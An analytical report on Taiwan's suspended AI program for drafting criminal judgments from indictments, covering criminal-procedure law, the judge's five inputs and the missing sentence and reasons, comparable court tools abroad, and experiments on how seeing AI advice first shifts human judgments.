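# Using AI to draft criminal judgments from indictments while the judge decides the case

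## What an indictment and a judgment do, and where drafting software fits

A prosecutor opens a criminal case in court with an indictment, and the court closes it with a judgment. For common offences such as drink-driving, the two documents share much of their content, including the driver, the road, the breath reading and the article of the criminal code. Some courts have built or tested software that uses this overlap to draft a judgment from the indictment. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts there, announced such a system in 2023 and later suspended it. The usual assurance is that the judge still decides the case and the software only writes up the result. Testing that assurance requires knowing what each document is for.

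### The indictment

Under Article 264 of Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure, as amended on 13 May 2026, an indictment must identify the defendant and set out the alleged facts, the evidence, and the articles of law that the defendant allegedly broke (Taipei City Government, *刑事訴訟法*, 2026). The prosecutor sends the case file and exhibits to the court at the same time, so software that works from the indictment alone starts with much less information than the judge.

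The indictment also limits the trial. Under Article 268, a court may not try an offence that the prosecutor has not charged. Under Article 300, it may convict under an article of law different from the one charged, but only for the same facts.

In a judgment of December 2025, the Supreme Court held that the charged facts are sufficient if they distinguish the offence from others, so that the court knows what it is trying and the defendant knows what to answer. The judgment is reprinted in *刑事訴訟法類* (蘇 [Su], 2026), a column on new criminal-procedure rulings. If the indictment is sketchy or slightly wrong, the trial court must establish the facts itself, as long as it stays within the same event. A thin or faulty indictment is therefore an ordinary input for drafting software, and the judge is responsible for repairing it.

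### The judgment

Article 308 requires every judgment to give reasons and to include an operative part, which states the outcome. A conviction must also state the facts of the offence, which the court may merge with the reasons. The operative part of a conviction names the offence and the sentence, and Article 309 adds items such as the rate at which the defendant may convert a short prison term into a fine.

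An acquittal needs no statement of the facts of the offence. If the prosecution has not proved the crime, there are no such facts to record, according to a High Court ruling quoted by Legis-pedia, a Taiwanese legal-information site. Copying the charged facts into the judgment as facts of the offence therefore presupposes a conviction.

In a conviction, those facts are the court's findings of fact, meaning what it holds to be proved, while the indictment is one party's account. The defendant is presumed innocent and the court may find facts only on evidence (Article 154), the prosecutor carries the burden of proof (Article 161), and the court must acquit if proof fails (Article 301). Suppose the indictment and the judgment both give a breath reading of 0.49 milligrams per litre. The indictment gives the figure as something the prosecutor undertakes to prove, but the judge can state it as a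 finding, even in identical words, only after looking at the test record, considering anything the driver had to say about it, and accepting the reading.

The judge does that work by free evaluation of evidence. Under Article 155 the court weighs evidence according to its own conviction, and no rule sets how many witnesses or documents are needed to prove a fact. But the court may not go against logic or common experience, or rely on evidence that is inadmissible or that it has not lawfully examined. A confession also cannot be the only evidence for a conviction (Article 156), so even when a driver admits everything, the judge must check other evidence, normally the alcohol reading.

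Reasons are the price of this freedom. Article 223 contains the general duty to give them, and Article 310 the list for an ordinary conviction. The court must set out:

- the evidence for the facts it found, and why that evidence proves them
- why it rejected any evidence in the defendant's favour
- the circumstances it weighed in fixing the sentence, with reasons for any increase, reduction or suspension
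- the law it applied, and the reasons for any confiscation or similar measure

A judgment with missing or contradictory reasons is unlawful in itself under Article 379, but the reasons do not have to prove every sentence in the facts section. In the ruling that 蘇 reprinted, the Supreme Court distinguished facts that satisfy an element of the offence from background, such as motive or earlier events, which needs no separate proof in the reasons. In a drink-driving case, the place where the defendant drank is usually background, but the reasons must prove that he drove and what his alcohol reading was.

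### Summary procedure

Most of the cases that drafting software is used for never get a full trial. Taiwan's summary procedure lets a court convict and sentence on the written record, and *New Rules for Summary Criminal Proceedings*, a newsletter from the law firm Lee and Li, describes two routes to it under Article 449. In the first, the prosecutor may apply for summary procedure when a confession during the investigation, or other existing evidence, is enough to establish guilt. In the second, the prosecutor brings an ordinary indictment, the defendant then confesses, and the court considers summary procedure suitable. Taoyuan District Court's *臺灣桃園地方法院刑事裁定* (2025) shows the second route in a forgery case, where the defendant confessed at a preparatory hearing and agreed to the change, and a panel of three judges passed the case to one of them for summary judgment. The prosecutor's document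 on the first route is technically an application, but Article 451 requires it to have the same contents as an indictment and gives it the same effect, so the word "indictment" can refer to both.

There is usually no hearing. The Tainan judge 陳 (Chen) explains that courts mostly decide these cases from the confession or the written evidence, and that the defendant receives the judgment by post. The Ministry of Justice's *Notice of Rights on Summary Trial for the Accused and Interested Parties* states that defendants may send in written opinions and evidence. Under Article 449, the court must question the defendant first where necessary, and it may impose only a fine, a suspended sentence, or a prison term or short detention that the defendant can convert into a fine or community service. The defendant can normally appeal to a panel of three judges at the same district court.

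A summary judgment can only be a conviction. If the prosecutor has applied for summary judgment and the judge concludes that an acquittal is right, the case goes to ordinary trial under Articles 451-1 and 452. This matters for drafting software because a judge who keeps a case on the summary track has taken a view on guilt before drafting begins.

The procedure entered the code in 1935, modelled on German and Japanese orders that punished minor offences through written proceedings. The Control Yuan, the state's oversight body, describes how later amendments turned the "order" into a "judgment" and widened the range of offences. It also records criticisms that the procedure now covers mid-level crime, that the conditions for starting it are too loose, and that the remedies against it are poor.

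### When the court may cite the indictment

A judge in a minor case need not retype the prosecutor's account. The permission varies with the kind of judgment:

| Kind of conviction | What the judgment must contain | What the court may take from the indictment by reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Articles 308–310) | Operative part, facts of the offence, full reasons | Nothing in these articles allows it |
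| Light sentence, such as a fine or up to six months convertible into one (Article 310-1) | Operative part, facts, names of the items of evidence, why the court rejected favourable evidence, articles of law | The facts, if the court's findings are the same |
| Summary judgment (Article 454) | Personal details, facts, names of the items of evidence, articles of law, the contents of the operative part, notice of appeal | The facts, evidence and articles of law, if the court's findings are the same |

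The condition in the last column is the most important legally. The court may cite the indictment where the facts *that the court has found* are the same as the facts alleged. Read this way, the code already requires the judge to reach a conclusion independently before using the prosecutor's words to express it.

Two drink-driving judgments show this in practice. In one, from the Judicial Yuan's online collection, the court covered the facts and evidence in a single sentence referring to the prosecutor's attached application. In the other, Taitung District Court's *臺灣臺東地方法院刑事簡易判決* (2025), the judge made changes before citing the rest of the application. The prosecutor had written that the rider was barefoot and looked suspicious, apparently as the ground for stopping him. The judge replaced this with bare feet and a dirty, badly fixed number plate, and added a police letter to the evidence.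 These changes show that somebody had read the file. It is unclear from the first judgment whether the judge checked everything and found nothing to change, or did not check.

The two defendants had almost identical readings, 0.49 and 0.48 milligrams per litre, and both admitted the offence, but one got two months and the other six. The defendant who got two months had no record and had been taking a feverish child to the doctor, while the other had several earlier convictions for offences of the same class. Both sentencing passages open with nearly the same stock wording about the dangers of drink-driving, and the differences appear in a few clauses further down.

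This complicates the case for drafting software, because the judge in a summary case may already need only one sentence to state the facts. Most of the remaining writing is the operative part and the explanation of the penalty. Article 454 doesn't list that explanation, although both judges gave one. Two judgments are a tiny sample, but they suggest that any large saving in drafting would have to come from the explanation, where the judge contributes most.

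### The workload

Taiwan has long aimed to reduce how much judges have to write. TIPLO (2004), a law office's note, explains that when the legislature amended the code in 2004, it simplified written convictions partly to free judges for serious cases; longer trials with cross-examination were on the way. According to Lee and Li, since June of that year a summary judgment has had to name the evidence but no longer has to describe its contents.

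The Taipei Times, relying on an unnamed source, reported that criminal judges handled 59.67 cases a month in 2022, up from 56.1 in 2013. That is a rise of about 6 per cent in nine years, so the argument for software rests more on the size of the caseload than on its growth.

Estimates of the drink-driving share differ because they count different things:

- The same unnamed source put it at one-quarter of the cases that criminal judges handle, which would be about 15 a month for each judge.
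- Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a law firm's article of November 2023, counts prosecutions: 40,800 in 2020 and 29,802 in 2021, or 21.4 and 17.9 per cent of criminal cases in those years.

The figures cover different years, so they do not necessarily conflict. The second set is better documented and shows that the share can change quickly, since prosecutions fell by 27 per cent in a year. Both sets give shares of cases, not hours. An admitted drink-driving case with a two-page judgment takes far less time than a contested fraud case, so a quarter of the cases is probably well under a quarter of the work.

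### Predicting an outcome and drafting to a decision

Software can do two quite different things with an indictment. It can estimate how the case will end:

P(outcome | indictment)

that is, the probability of each outcome given the text of the charge. Or it can produce a text once somebody has settled the outcome:

draft = f(indictment, judge's recorded decision)

*透過起訴書輔助法院判決* ("Using Indictments to Assist Judges in Judging"), an older Taiwanese thesis on larceny, is an example of prediction. It was written while Taiwan was preparing to bring in lay judges, and was meant to help them, defendants and professional judges. Earlier experiments had mostly trained on finished judgments, but the thesis used indictments because only these exist before the result is known. It paired each prediction with similar past cases, some with the predicted outcome and some without it. The best average macro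 F1 score was 0.665, with few indictments to learn from and outcomes spread unevenly across the categories.

That score is a macro F1, the plain average of the program's F1 scores for each outcome, however rare, so it does not mean that the program got two cases in three right. For each outcome, precision (P) is the share of the program's predictions of that outcome that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of the real instances that it found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). In an invented set of 100 cases with 95 convictions and 5 acquittals, a program that always predicts "guilty" is right 95 times. Its F1 is about 0.97 for convictions and 0 for acquittals, so its macro F1 is only 0.49. The measure is useful here because a court cannot disregard the rare outcome.

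A current language model might well score above 0.665, but predicting a verdict would still not be the same as deciding a case. Even a perfectly calibrated 97 per cent chance of conviction describes how courts have treated cases with similar indictments. It is not evidence against this particular defendant, which Article 154 requires.

Software that drafts from a judge's decision avoids prediction only for the parts of the decision the judge has recorded. If the judge enters "guilty" and the article of law but no sentence, the software must either leave the sentence blank or estimate it from the indictment, the finding of guilt and the law, which is prediction. The same applies to any reason the judge never gave. Accounts of Taiwan's program differ on this point. Winkler Partners list the sentence among the matters that stay with the judge, while the Taipei Times reported that the program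 would use precedent to gauge it.

A judge can change even a full draft, but two known biases give reason to doubt how freely people do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, by following its errors or by missing what it omits. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or proposal on a later decision, even when it should carry no weight. A drafted "two months" could influence a judge in this way. The proposed remedy is a decision-first design, in which the judge records the decision before the software produces any draft. In a draft-first design, the software proposes a text, and with it an outcome, before the judge has recorded a decision.

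The premise to test is therefore that the judge decides guilt and the applicable law, and the software then drafts the judgment. Taken literally, this premise does not cover the sentence or the findings and reasons that support the conviction.

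## Existing drafting tools and when each asks for the judge's decision

This section starts with Taiwan's program because two published accounts list both what the judge would enter and what the program would produce. Comparing the lists shows which parts of a judgment the judge would decide before seeing a draft. The section also asks what the judge decides before seeing a draft with the tools in Los Angeles, Brazil, Shenzhen and South Korea, though less is clear about them.

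### The Judicial Yuan's program

In July 2023 the Judicial Yuan published its Digital Policy 2.0 plan. It covered remote hearings, electronic procedure, electronic case management and "i-Justice", a heading for AI uses ranging from customer-service assistants to automatic drafts of judgments. Welch reports in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Taiwan’s AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5* that the planners wanted to extend drafting to case types with heavy caseloads and repetitive content, such as theft, hit-and-run, loan repayment and damages for car accidents. He also found that the plan discussed none of the risks of using generative AI in judicial decisions.

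The Judicial Yuan itself announced the program on 27 August, having commissioned Chunghwa Telecom, a telephone company, to build it. The program was trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021, and Winkler Partners write that several judges repeatedly examined its output while it was being adjusted. The unnamed source behind the first Taipei Times report said judges had been happy with the preliminary results. Neither account gives an error rate, so there is very little evidence of how good the drafts are.

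Sources disagree about the model. The newspaper's source called it MT5, Winkler Partners call it TMT5, and Welch, citing the plan, writes that Chunghwa's T5 model relied on GPT-2. The first two names suggest mT5, a multilingual model that Google released in 2020. A model of this type takes in one text and produces another, so a developer can train it on pairs, such as an indictment and the judgment that followed. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues a given text. The program may have combined the two, or the plan may describe an earlier version. Both models were already dated in 2023, and a current one would write much better prose. But where it got the sentence and the reasons would still depend on what the judge enters.

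The training rulings stop in 2021 and reflect sentencing habits up to then, so the model would not account for later changes in penalties unless the developer added them.

The Judicial Yuan chose to begin with drink-driving and assisting fraud because, according to Winkler Partners, the facts are relatively simple and there is a single charge. But a later Taipei Times report lists fraud, money laundering and unsafe driving. If prosecutors charge money laundering together with fraud, the case has more than one charge, so it is doubtful that assisting fraud was as uniform a category as drink-driving.

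Welch reports that Lai Wuzhi, who headed the Judicial Yuan's information office, expected judges to use the program for drink-driving and fraud cases by the end of September 2023, for drug cases by December, and for car-accident damages and debt cancellation in 2024. On this timetable, the courts would have had only about two months of experience with the simplest cases before starting on drug cases.

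### What the judge entered and what came out

The judge would select an "auto-generate" option for the case and then set five things:

- guilty or not guilty
- whether the defendant confessed or denied the charge
- which articles of law apply
- whether to cite the indictment for the facts of the crime
- whether the judgment should include procedural or substantive articles

The program would then produce a complete draft, with the operative part, the sentence, the facts, the reasons and the articles of law.

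The English sources garble the fourth item, so its wording here is a reconstruction. Winkler Partners write "whether the facts of the crime are cited in the indictment", which makes little sense as a choice for the judge, since an indictment always states the alleged facts. The first Taipei Times report says the judge specifies whether "corpus delicti" is met, which it explains as the principle that nobody should be convicted without sufficient evidence that a crime occurred. Such a field would matter a great deal, because the judge would confirm the proof separately from the verdict.

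"Corpus delicti" is probably a mistranslation of 犯罪事實, the ordinary Chinese term for the facts of a crime. A translator looking for a legal equivalent could easily have chosen the phrase, and it occupies the same place in the list. On this reading, the judge was choosing how to present the facts, which also fits the citation rule in Article 454, and only the word "guilty" recorded that the evidence was sufficient. The later Taipei Times report seems to contain a similar error. It says judges click on whether the defendant "entered a plea deal", which most likely refers to the confession option.

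Setting the five entries against the parts of the draft shows how much the program had to find elsewhere:

| Part of the draft | What the judge had entered | What remained for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and offence | Guilty or not guilty; articles of law | Standard wording |
| Sentence | Nothing, on either published account | The type and length of the penalty |
| Facts | Whether to cite the indictment | A full statement, if the judge chose not to cite |
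| Reasons on the evidence | Confession or denial | Why the evidence proves the facts, and why any defence fails |
| Reasons on the sentence | Confession or denial | Every other circumstance of the offence and the offender |
| Legal basis | Articles of law; which kind to include | Very little |

### The missing sentence

The Judicial Yuan's position was that judges have the final authority over the facts, the law and the sentence. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, a master's thesis by Liu (2026), lists the official press releases, and the title of the one from 27 August ends with an assurance that judges themselves still decide the core of adjudication. But the five entries do not include a sentence for the defendant, while the draft did. The Taipei Times reported that the program would gauge this sentence from precedent.

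The two statements are compatible if "decide" means making the final decision, since the judge could always change the penalty in the draft or reject the draft. In that case, the judge decided guilt and the applicable law before the program wrote the draft, but decided the penalty after seeing it. The Judicial Yuan's assurance covers both arrangements without distinguishing them.

The program might instead have left a blank for the sentence, or had a sixth field that nobody reported. Winkler Partners' description of a "complete draft judgment" that includes sentencing is evidence against the blank, and the newspaper's remark about gauging the sentence is evidence against the extra field. But Winkler Partners were summarising the system for clients, and the newspaper relied on one anonymous person. The gap is likely, but neither account includes a user manual or screenshot that could settle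 the question.

If the gap was real, it was serious, because admitted drink-driving cases look the same in these five fields. The two defendants discussed earlier had almost the same reading but were sentenced to two months and six months. Both had confessed to the same kind of offence, so the judges would presumably have made the same entries, and any difference between the drafted sentences would have had to come from the indictment. The feverish child in the first case could have influenced the draft only if the prosecutor had mentioned the trip to the doctor.

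A third case would produce the same entries again. In 2025 the Changhua District Court sentenced a farmer to two months, convertible into a fine at NT$1,000 a day. He had driven with a reading of 0.27 and caused an accident in which someone was hurt. For the facts and the evidence, the court simply referred to the prosecutor's attached application. Its own writing is almost entirely about the sentence, and the circumstances came from several places:

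- The court took an earlier drink-driving conviction from a High Court record sheet. It had ended in 50 days' detention, but more than 24 years had passed, and the judge counted that in the defendant's favour.
- The court took his schooling and occupation from the record of his police interview.
- It also gave weight to his admission and to a settlement he had reached with a witness.

Only the admission is among the five entries. A program could probably find the alcohol reading and the accident in the indictment, but the record sheet and the interview are in the case file. An error could easily change the result. For example, a program that detected a previous conviction of the same kind but not its date might well propose a heavier penalty than two months, and the explanation would still read normally.

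The Judicial Yuan also had a separate tool for sentencing. Liu's list includes a release of 6 February 2023 on the launch of an AI sentencing information system, timed for the new procedure in which lay "citizen judges" sit with professional ones. Neither Winkler Partners nor the Taipei Times connects it with the drafting program. In *Judges and Algorithms*, a thesis on sentencing systems and the legitimacy of punishment, Ho (2025) argues that such systems can make sentences more consistent but may also narrow the judge's discretion. The two kinds of tool also differ in practice, because a judge who consults a sentencing database knows that its figures concern other cases, while any figure in the operative part of a draft is already presented as this defendant's sentence.

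### The missing reasons

The entries also left out the reasons for the verdict. When the judge ticks "guilty" and "confession" and the breath test is in order, standard wording may be enough to justify the verdict. But when the judge ticks "guilty" and "denial", the judgment has to explain why the defence fails, and none of the five fields contains that explanation. The program would have to infer it from the indictment, if the prosecutor had dealt with the defence there, or compose a plausible one from past cases.

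An acquittal would be harder still to draft. A judge who ticks "not guilty" has usually found a weakness in the indictment, such as a doubtful test or an unreliable witness, but has no field in which to explain it. The program would have to write the reasons for acquitting from that same indictment, which the prosecutor wrote to support a conviction. The judge would probably do better to write the judgment from scratch.

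After receiving the draft, the judge could edit it or, according to the Taipei Times' source, enter it immediately as the ruling if satisfied. Most of the promised time saving comes from entering the draft without edits, but then one reading by one judge might be the only check on the sentence and the reasons before they took effect.

### The public dispute

Some legislators worried that the system would become a "guilty judgment generator". The Judicial Yuan answered that the program only drafts, while judges determine the facts and make the final decision. This is a good answer to the charge that the program picks the verdict, because the judge enters the verdict first, but it does not address the imbalance between convictions and acquittals. Welch cites a conviction rate of 96.7 per cent for 2016, so a model trained on Taiwanese judgments would have had comparatively few acquittals to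 learn from. The not-guilty option is irrelevant for cases that stay on the summary track, since summary judgments can only be convictions.

Broader criticism came on 26 September 2023, when the Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaigning organisation, held a press conference on the program. The Taiwan Bar Association was among the groups that raised concerns. Their objections, set out in the later Taipei Times report, were more specific than the legislators' slogan.

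The Judicial Yuan had described the program as a tool that could "instantly analyze criminal facts and evidence" in indictments. The groups began by doubting that it could do this if it worked only from indictments and old judgments, without access to the case files. Their doubt seems justified. An indictment contains the prosecutor's description of the evidence, so a program can check whether that description is consistent but cannot detect that the test record shows a different number from the one in the indictment. The Judicial Yuan could reply that examining the file is the judge's job, which would be consistent with everything else it said, but would also mean that the program contributes less to the writing.

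The groups complained that the Judicial Yuan had not disclosed the period the training data covered, although the newspaper had printed the years 1996 to 2021 a month earlier, citing an anonymous source. They also wanted to know how the contractor had built the database, whether Chunghwa or the Judicial Yuan stored and managed it, how the contractor dealt with biased or inadequate material, and who would be liable in a dispute. They proposed that lawyers, prosecutors and others should be able to inspect the database. Winkler Partners also record a public worry that many past judgments were wrong and that a model trained on them would repeat the errors.

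With access to the database, researchers could check, for instance, whether sentences for similar readings differed between courts or groups of defendants. To find out why the program proposed a particular sentence in a given case, they would also need to run the program on test cases, because a neural network does not store its training judgments as rules that a lawyer could read.

The groups' more fundamental objection was about reasons. They accepted that judges would issue the rulings, but pointed out that "the reasons leading to the rulings are generated by AI" and might contain mistakes that the user would not detect. This objection holds even if the judge studies the file carefully and makes every entry correctly, because the published explanation of the judge's verdict still comes from a program that had no information about how the judge reached it. The Judicial Yuan replied that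 judges keep the final say, which addresses authority over the result but leaves open whether the published reasons are the ones on which the judge acted.

The groups also feared that the system might not record judges' changes accurately. Without an accurate record, nobody could later tell whether a judge had rewritten a draft or accepted it unread.

Two of their arguments were weaker. They cited a Purdue University study in which, according to the newspaper, 40 per cent of people could not detect errors in AI content that was less than 50 per cent accurate. This is weak evidence about judges, who know the law and have the file in front of them. They also claimed that no court elsewhere had used AI to help judges draft rulings, but Welch had already described two judges who had used ChatGPT earlier that year. One, in Colombia, used it in deciding whether an autistic child should receive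 free health services. The other, in Punjab, India, asked it about the case law on bail where the attacker had acted with cruelty. Welch accuses both of asking the chatbot to decide the case, but the question he quotes from the Punjab judge is about the law in general and doesn't support that accusation.

### Postponement and suspension

The Judicial Yuan responded to the groups in a press release on 27 September, the day after their press conference. On 6 October, only 40 days after the original announcement, it said in the title of another press release that it was preparing reference guidelines and carefully assessing when to put the system into service.

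The Judicial Yuan then postponed the trial from September to November 2023 and made it smaller. Winkler Partners report that two courts would take part, the Shilin District Court in Taipei and the Tainan District Court, and that they would use the program only for drink-driving and no longer for assisting fraud. This reduced the number of people a bad draft could affect and removed the less uniform of the two offences. Nothing in Winkler Partners' account suggests that the Judicial Yuan changed what the judge would enter, so the smaller trial would have had the same gap in the sentence and the reasons.

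It is uncertain whether the trial of the system took place. Winkler Partners wrote on 1 November 2023 that courts had not yet applied the system to cases. Liu's 2026 abstract mentions its suspension but no results from Shilin or Tainan. The abstract's word for suspension, 暫緩, means putting something off for the time being, and it can apply to plans that have not started as well as to work in progress. So it is quite possible that the program never produced a draft for a real defendant. The only tests that certainly happened were the judges' reviews during development and a system test in late September, and neither shows how judges behave with a full caseload and a real deadline.

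The Taiwanese episode therefore provides good evidence about a design and the objections to it, but almost none about its effects. It doesn't show whether judges corrected the drafts.

### Taiwan in 2026

The program does not seem to have returned. In the Judicial Yuan's *Policy Plans for 2026* (2025), the sections on judicial efficiency and judges' knowledge include renewing the sentencing information system and revising sample drafts for judges, but no software that drafts judgments. This is fairly weak evidence, since the plan covers the courts' information systems separately. The Judicial Yuan's guideline on AI is better evidence. According to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範*, the guideline limits AI to helping judges with research, summaries and workflow, and requires judges to weigh evidence, find facts, apply the law and decide the sentence themselves. A program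 that proposed a sentence would be hard to fit within those permitted uses.

Liu proposes a traffic-light scheme for the boundary. The red zone, closed to generative AI, contains the core of a judgment: how the judge becomes convinced, the findings of fact and the application of the law. Routine enforcement documents are in the green zone if a person confirms them at the end. The 2023 program arguably stayed out of the red zone on the verdict, because the judge decided guilt before ticking "guilty" and the program only wrote up the result. But it entered the red zone on the sentence and on any reasons that the judge never supplied.

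In January 2026 about 82 judges attended a course at the Taichung District Court, where a colleague demonstrated AI tools for summarising files, ordering chat messages by time, researching law and drafting opinions. NOWnews' *從「卷宗山」到數據雲 台中地院研習AI司法數位轉型* reports his advice to spend the time saved on finding facts and weighing values. A court system can therefore suspend its official drafting program and still have judges who draft with AI. If they use general tools, they may have no set order of steps and no form for recording their decision before drafting.

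AI-drafted text may also enter judgments through the prosecution. The Ministry of Justice, which oversees prosecutors, launched a language-model project in June 2026. 聯合新聞網's *法務部啟動主權AI計畫 鄭銘謙：聰明還須要可以信任* reports that the ministry wants the model to help write first drafts in common, repetitive case types, and that prosecution is one of the first areas. The report does not specify whether these drafts include indictments. If they do, a judge who cites the facts from an indictment under Article 454 would be adopting machine-drafted text even if the court had no drafting program. The legal condition for citing the indictment would not change, but the judge might be the first person to check those facts closely against the evidence.

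Judges in Taiwan also use human drafters. Their legal assistants routinely draft judgments, although this is not on the official list of their duties. *法官助理草擬裁判書掀議 司改會提4訴求籲改善勞權* (羅, 2026) reports that the Judicial Reform Foundation proposed regulating the practice in June 2026. Under its draft rule, the judge would have to give the assistant the gist of the ruling and the reasons for being convinced. The assistant would record both, and the court would keep the editing history of every version in an electronic form that outsiders could check. The foundation wants to stop a minority of judges from leaving the whole decision to their assistants.

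This is a stricter decision-first design than the 2023 program, whose five entries gave the gist of the ruling but left out the sentence and almost all of the reasons. The comparison also slightly supports machine drafting. If a judge can currently tell an assistant to write up a decision without leaving any record of the instruction, a program that stored even five entries would document more than present practice does. Critics of machine-written reasons have to explain why assistant-written reasons are better. Their best answer is probably that an assistant can read the file and ask the judge what he or she meant.

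### Tools in other courts

Los Angeles has the clearest example of AI drafting outside Taiwan. About six civil judges there began using a platform called Learned Hand in February 2026. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), which relies on the Los Angeles Times, the software condenses hundreds of pages of filings, summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of a judge's work. A tentative ruling shows the parties before a hearing how the judge is inclined to decide a motion.

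The report doesn't mention a step in which the judge records an outcome before the draft appears. If there isn't one, this is a draft-first design, because a draft ruling has to grant or deny something. Two features make that less worrying than it would be in Taiwan. First, the software works from civil filings, which are less one-sided than an indictment because each side normally puts its case in writing. Second, a tentative ruling comes before the argument, so the losing side can point out a mistake to the judge, whereas a defendant in a Taiwanese summary case usually has no hearing. But a judge who has published a tentative ruling may be reluctant to abandon it, and the report doesn't make clear how often the six judges do.

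South Korea has started with a tool for legal research rather than drafting. The courts' administrative office opened a pilot of its own generative AI system in February 2026. 이 explains in *판사도 AI 도움받는다…'재판지원 인공지능 시스템' 시범 오픈* that judges and court staff ask it questions and receive a summary of the relevant law, with the precedents and statutes so they can check the answer. The system draws on judgments, court rules, practice manuals and commentaries, and runs on the courts' own infrastructure instead of relying on an outside company's model. The office warns that some answers may be wrong and leaves the final judgment and responsibility to the user.

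This system does not draft judgments, so the judge has no decision to record before seeing a draft. That could change gradually. The office plans to add case summaries and analysis of the issues. The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts* reports that experts are calling for clear limits as the judiciary plans a broader role for AI. Listing the issues already involves a view of which questions will decide the case, although it leaves the answers open.

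Shenzhen, in southern China, operates on a much larger scale. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business publication, reports that AI has taken part in more than 600,000 cases there. It also reports the principle that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. Neither point establishes whether judges decide before AI drafts the judgment. "Taking part" could mean anything from sorting documents to writing the judgment, and a court can hold the judge responsible whether the judge decided before the draft or merely signed it afterwards.

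*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, dividing it into tools for core judicial functions, court management and dealings with the public. Only tools in the first group could propose an outcome, so a country's figures for "AI in the courts" are of little use here unless they separate these groups. It remains unconfirmed whether the Brazilian tools ask for the judge's decision before or after they produce a draft.

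The same is true of a reported experiment at the Rotterdam District Court in the Netherlands with software for writing the reasons for criminal sentences. It would be a particularly close comparison because the Taiwanese judge had no field for sentencing reasons. A court that wanted to copy the experiment would first have to find out whether the Rotterdam judges decide the sentence and state their grounds before the software writes anything.

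| Tool or proposal | Inputs | Output | Decision before or after the draft? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial Yuan, Taiwan | Indictment and the judge's five entries | Complete criminal judgment | Before, for guilt and law; apparently after, for the sentence; no field for full reasons | Suspended; use on real cases unconfirmed |
| Judicial Reform Foundation's rule for human assistants, Taiwan | Gist of the ruling and the judge's reasons | Draft judgment by an assistant | Before | Proposed in June 2026 |
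| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | Court filings and samples of a judge's work | Summaries and tentative civil rulings | Apparently after | Pilot with about six judges since February 2026 |
| Court AI platform, South Korea | Questions from judges and staff | Legal research with sources | No draft judgment | Pilot since February 2026 |
| Shenzhen courts, China | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AI involved in over 600,000 cases by June 2026 |
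| Brazilian courts | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Courts are integrating AI |

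## How seeing a draft changes a decision

According to the published accounts, a judge using Taiwan's program would have decided guilt before seeing the draft and the sentence after seeing it. Experiments can show whether that order matters, but no published experiment appears to have had real judges review draft criminal judgments. The evidence therefore has to come from similar tasks: lay people judging guilt, doctors correcting drafted messages, law students checking court files, and judges passing sentence in hypothetical cases.

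The experiments measure three separate effects. People may follow a wrong proposal, miss something that a draft omits or misstates, or shift their own figure towards a number they have been shown. A safeguard against one effect may not reduce the other two.

### Judging guilt before or after the AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants in three short criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, and participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third.

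Half of the participants gave their own judgment and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or modify. The other half confirmed or modified the AI's rating first and then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, the results were:

| Result in the third case | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
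| Own judgment was correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.29 (Cramer's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1). People who had already seen the wrong rating made much worse judgments, even though the rating was no longer in front of them.

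But judging first protected people only until they saw the AI's rating. In that group, 49 people had the right answer at the start and 32 had it at the end. Another 32 ended on "medium" and only ten accepted the AI's rating, so the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. A judge cannot choose "medium" and has to acquit if the doubt is reasonable.

The form may explain part of the drop. To disagree, a participant had to click "modify" and pick a new rating. Someone modifying "high" may move it down one step instead of going back to an earlier answer of "low". Judges could easily treat a draft the same way, adjusting the text instead of returning to what they first thought.

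A second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI ratings. This time participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the testimony pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, compared with 28.2 for people who had seen the AI's rating. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8, respectively. Each difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 and 0.48), usually considered a medium-sized effect.

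The advantage of judging first again disappeared once the wrong rating was on the screen. About 31 per cent of those who judged first were then right in all three of these cases, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

Seeing correct advice first helped people in the first experiment. Of those who saw the AI's advice before judging, 63.2 per cent were right in both of the cases where the AI was correct, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who judged first. There was no significant difference in the larger experiment, so the benefit is doubtful.

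The participants were lay people working online on invented cases. Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the answers obvious, reasoning that the problem must be serious if errors can mislead people even then. That reasoning is fair, but a judge has legal training, a real case file and a duty to give reasons, any of which might reduce the effect.

### Making people answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

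On the questions that the AI got wrong, the participants picked the right ingredient:

- 49 per cent of the time with no AI
- 8 per cent of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately
- 27 per cent of the time with the three slower designs, taken together

The slower designs reduced agreement with the wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent, but people still did far worse than they would have without help.

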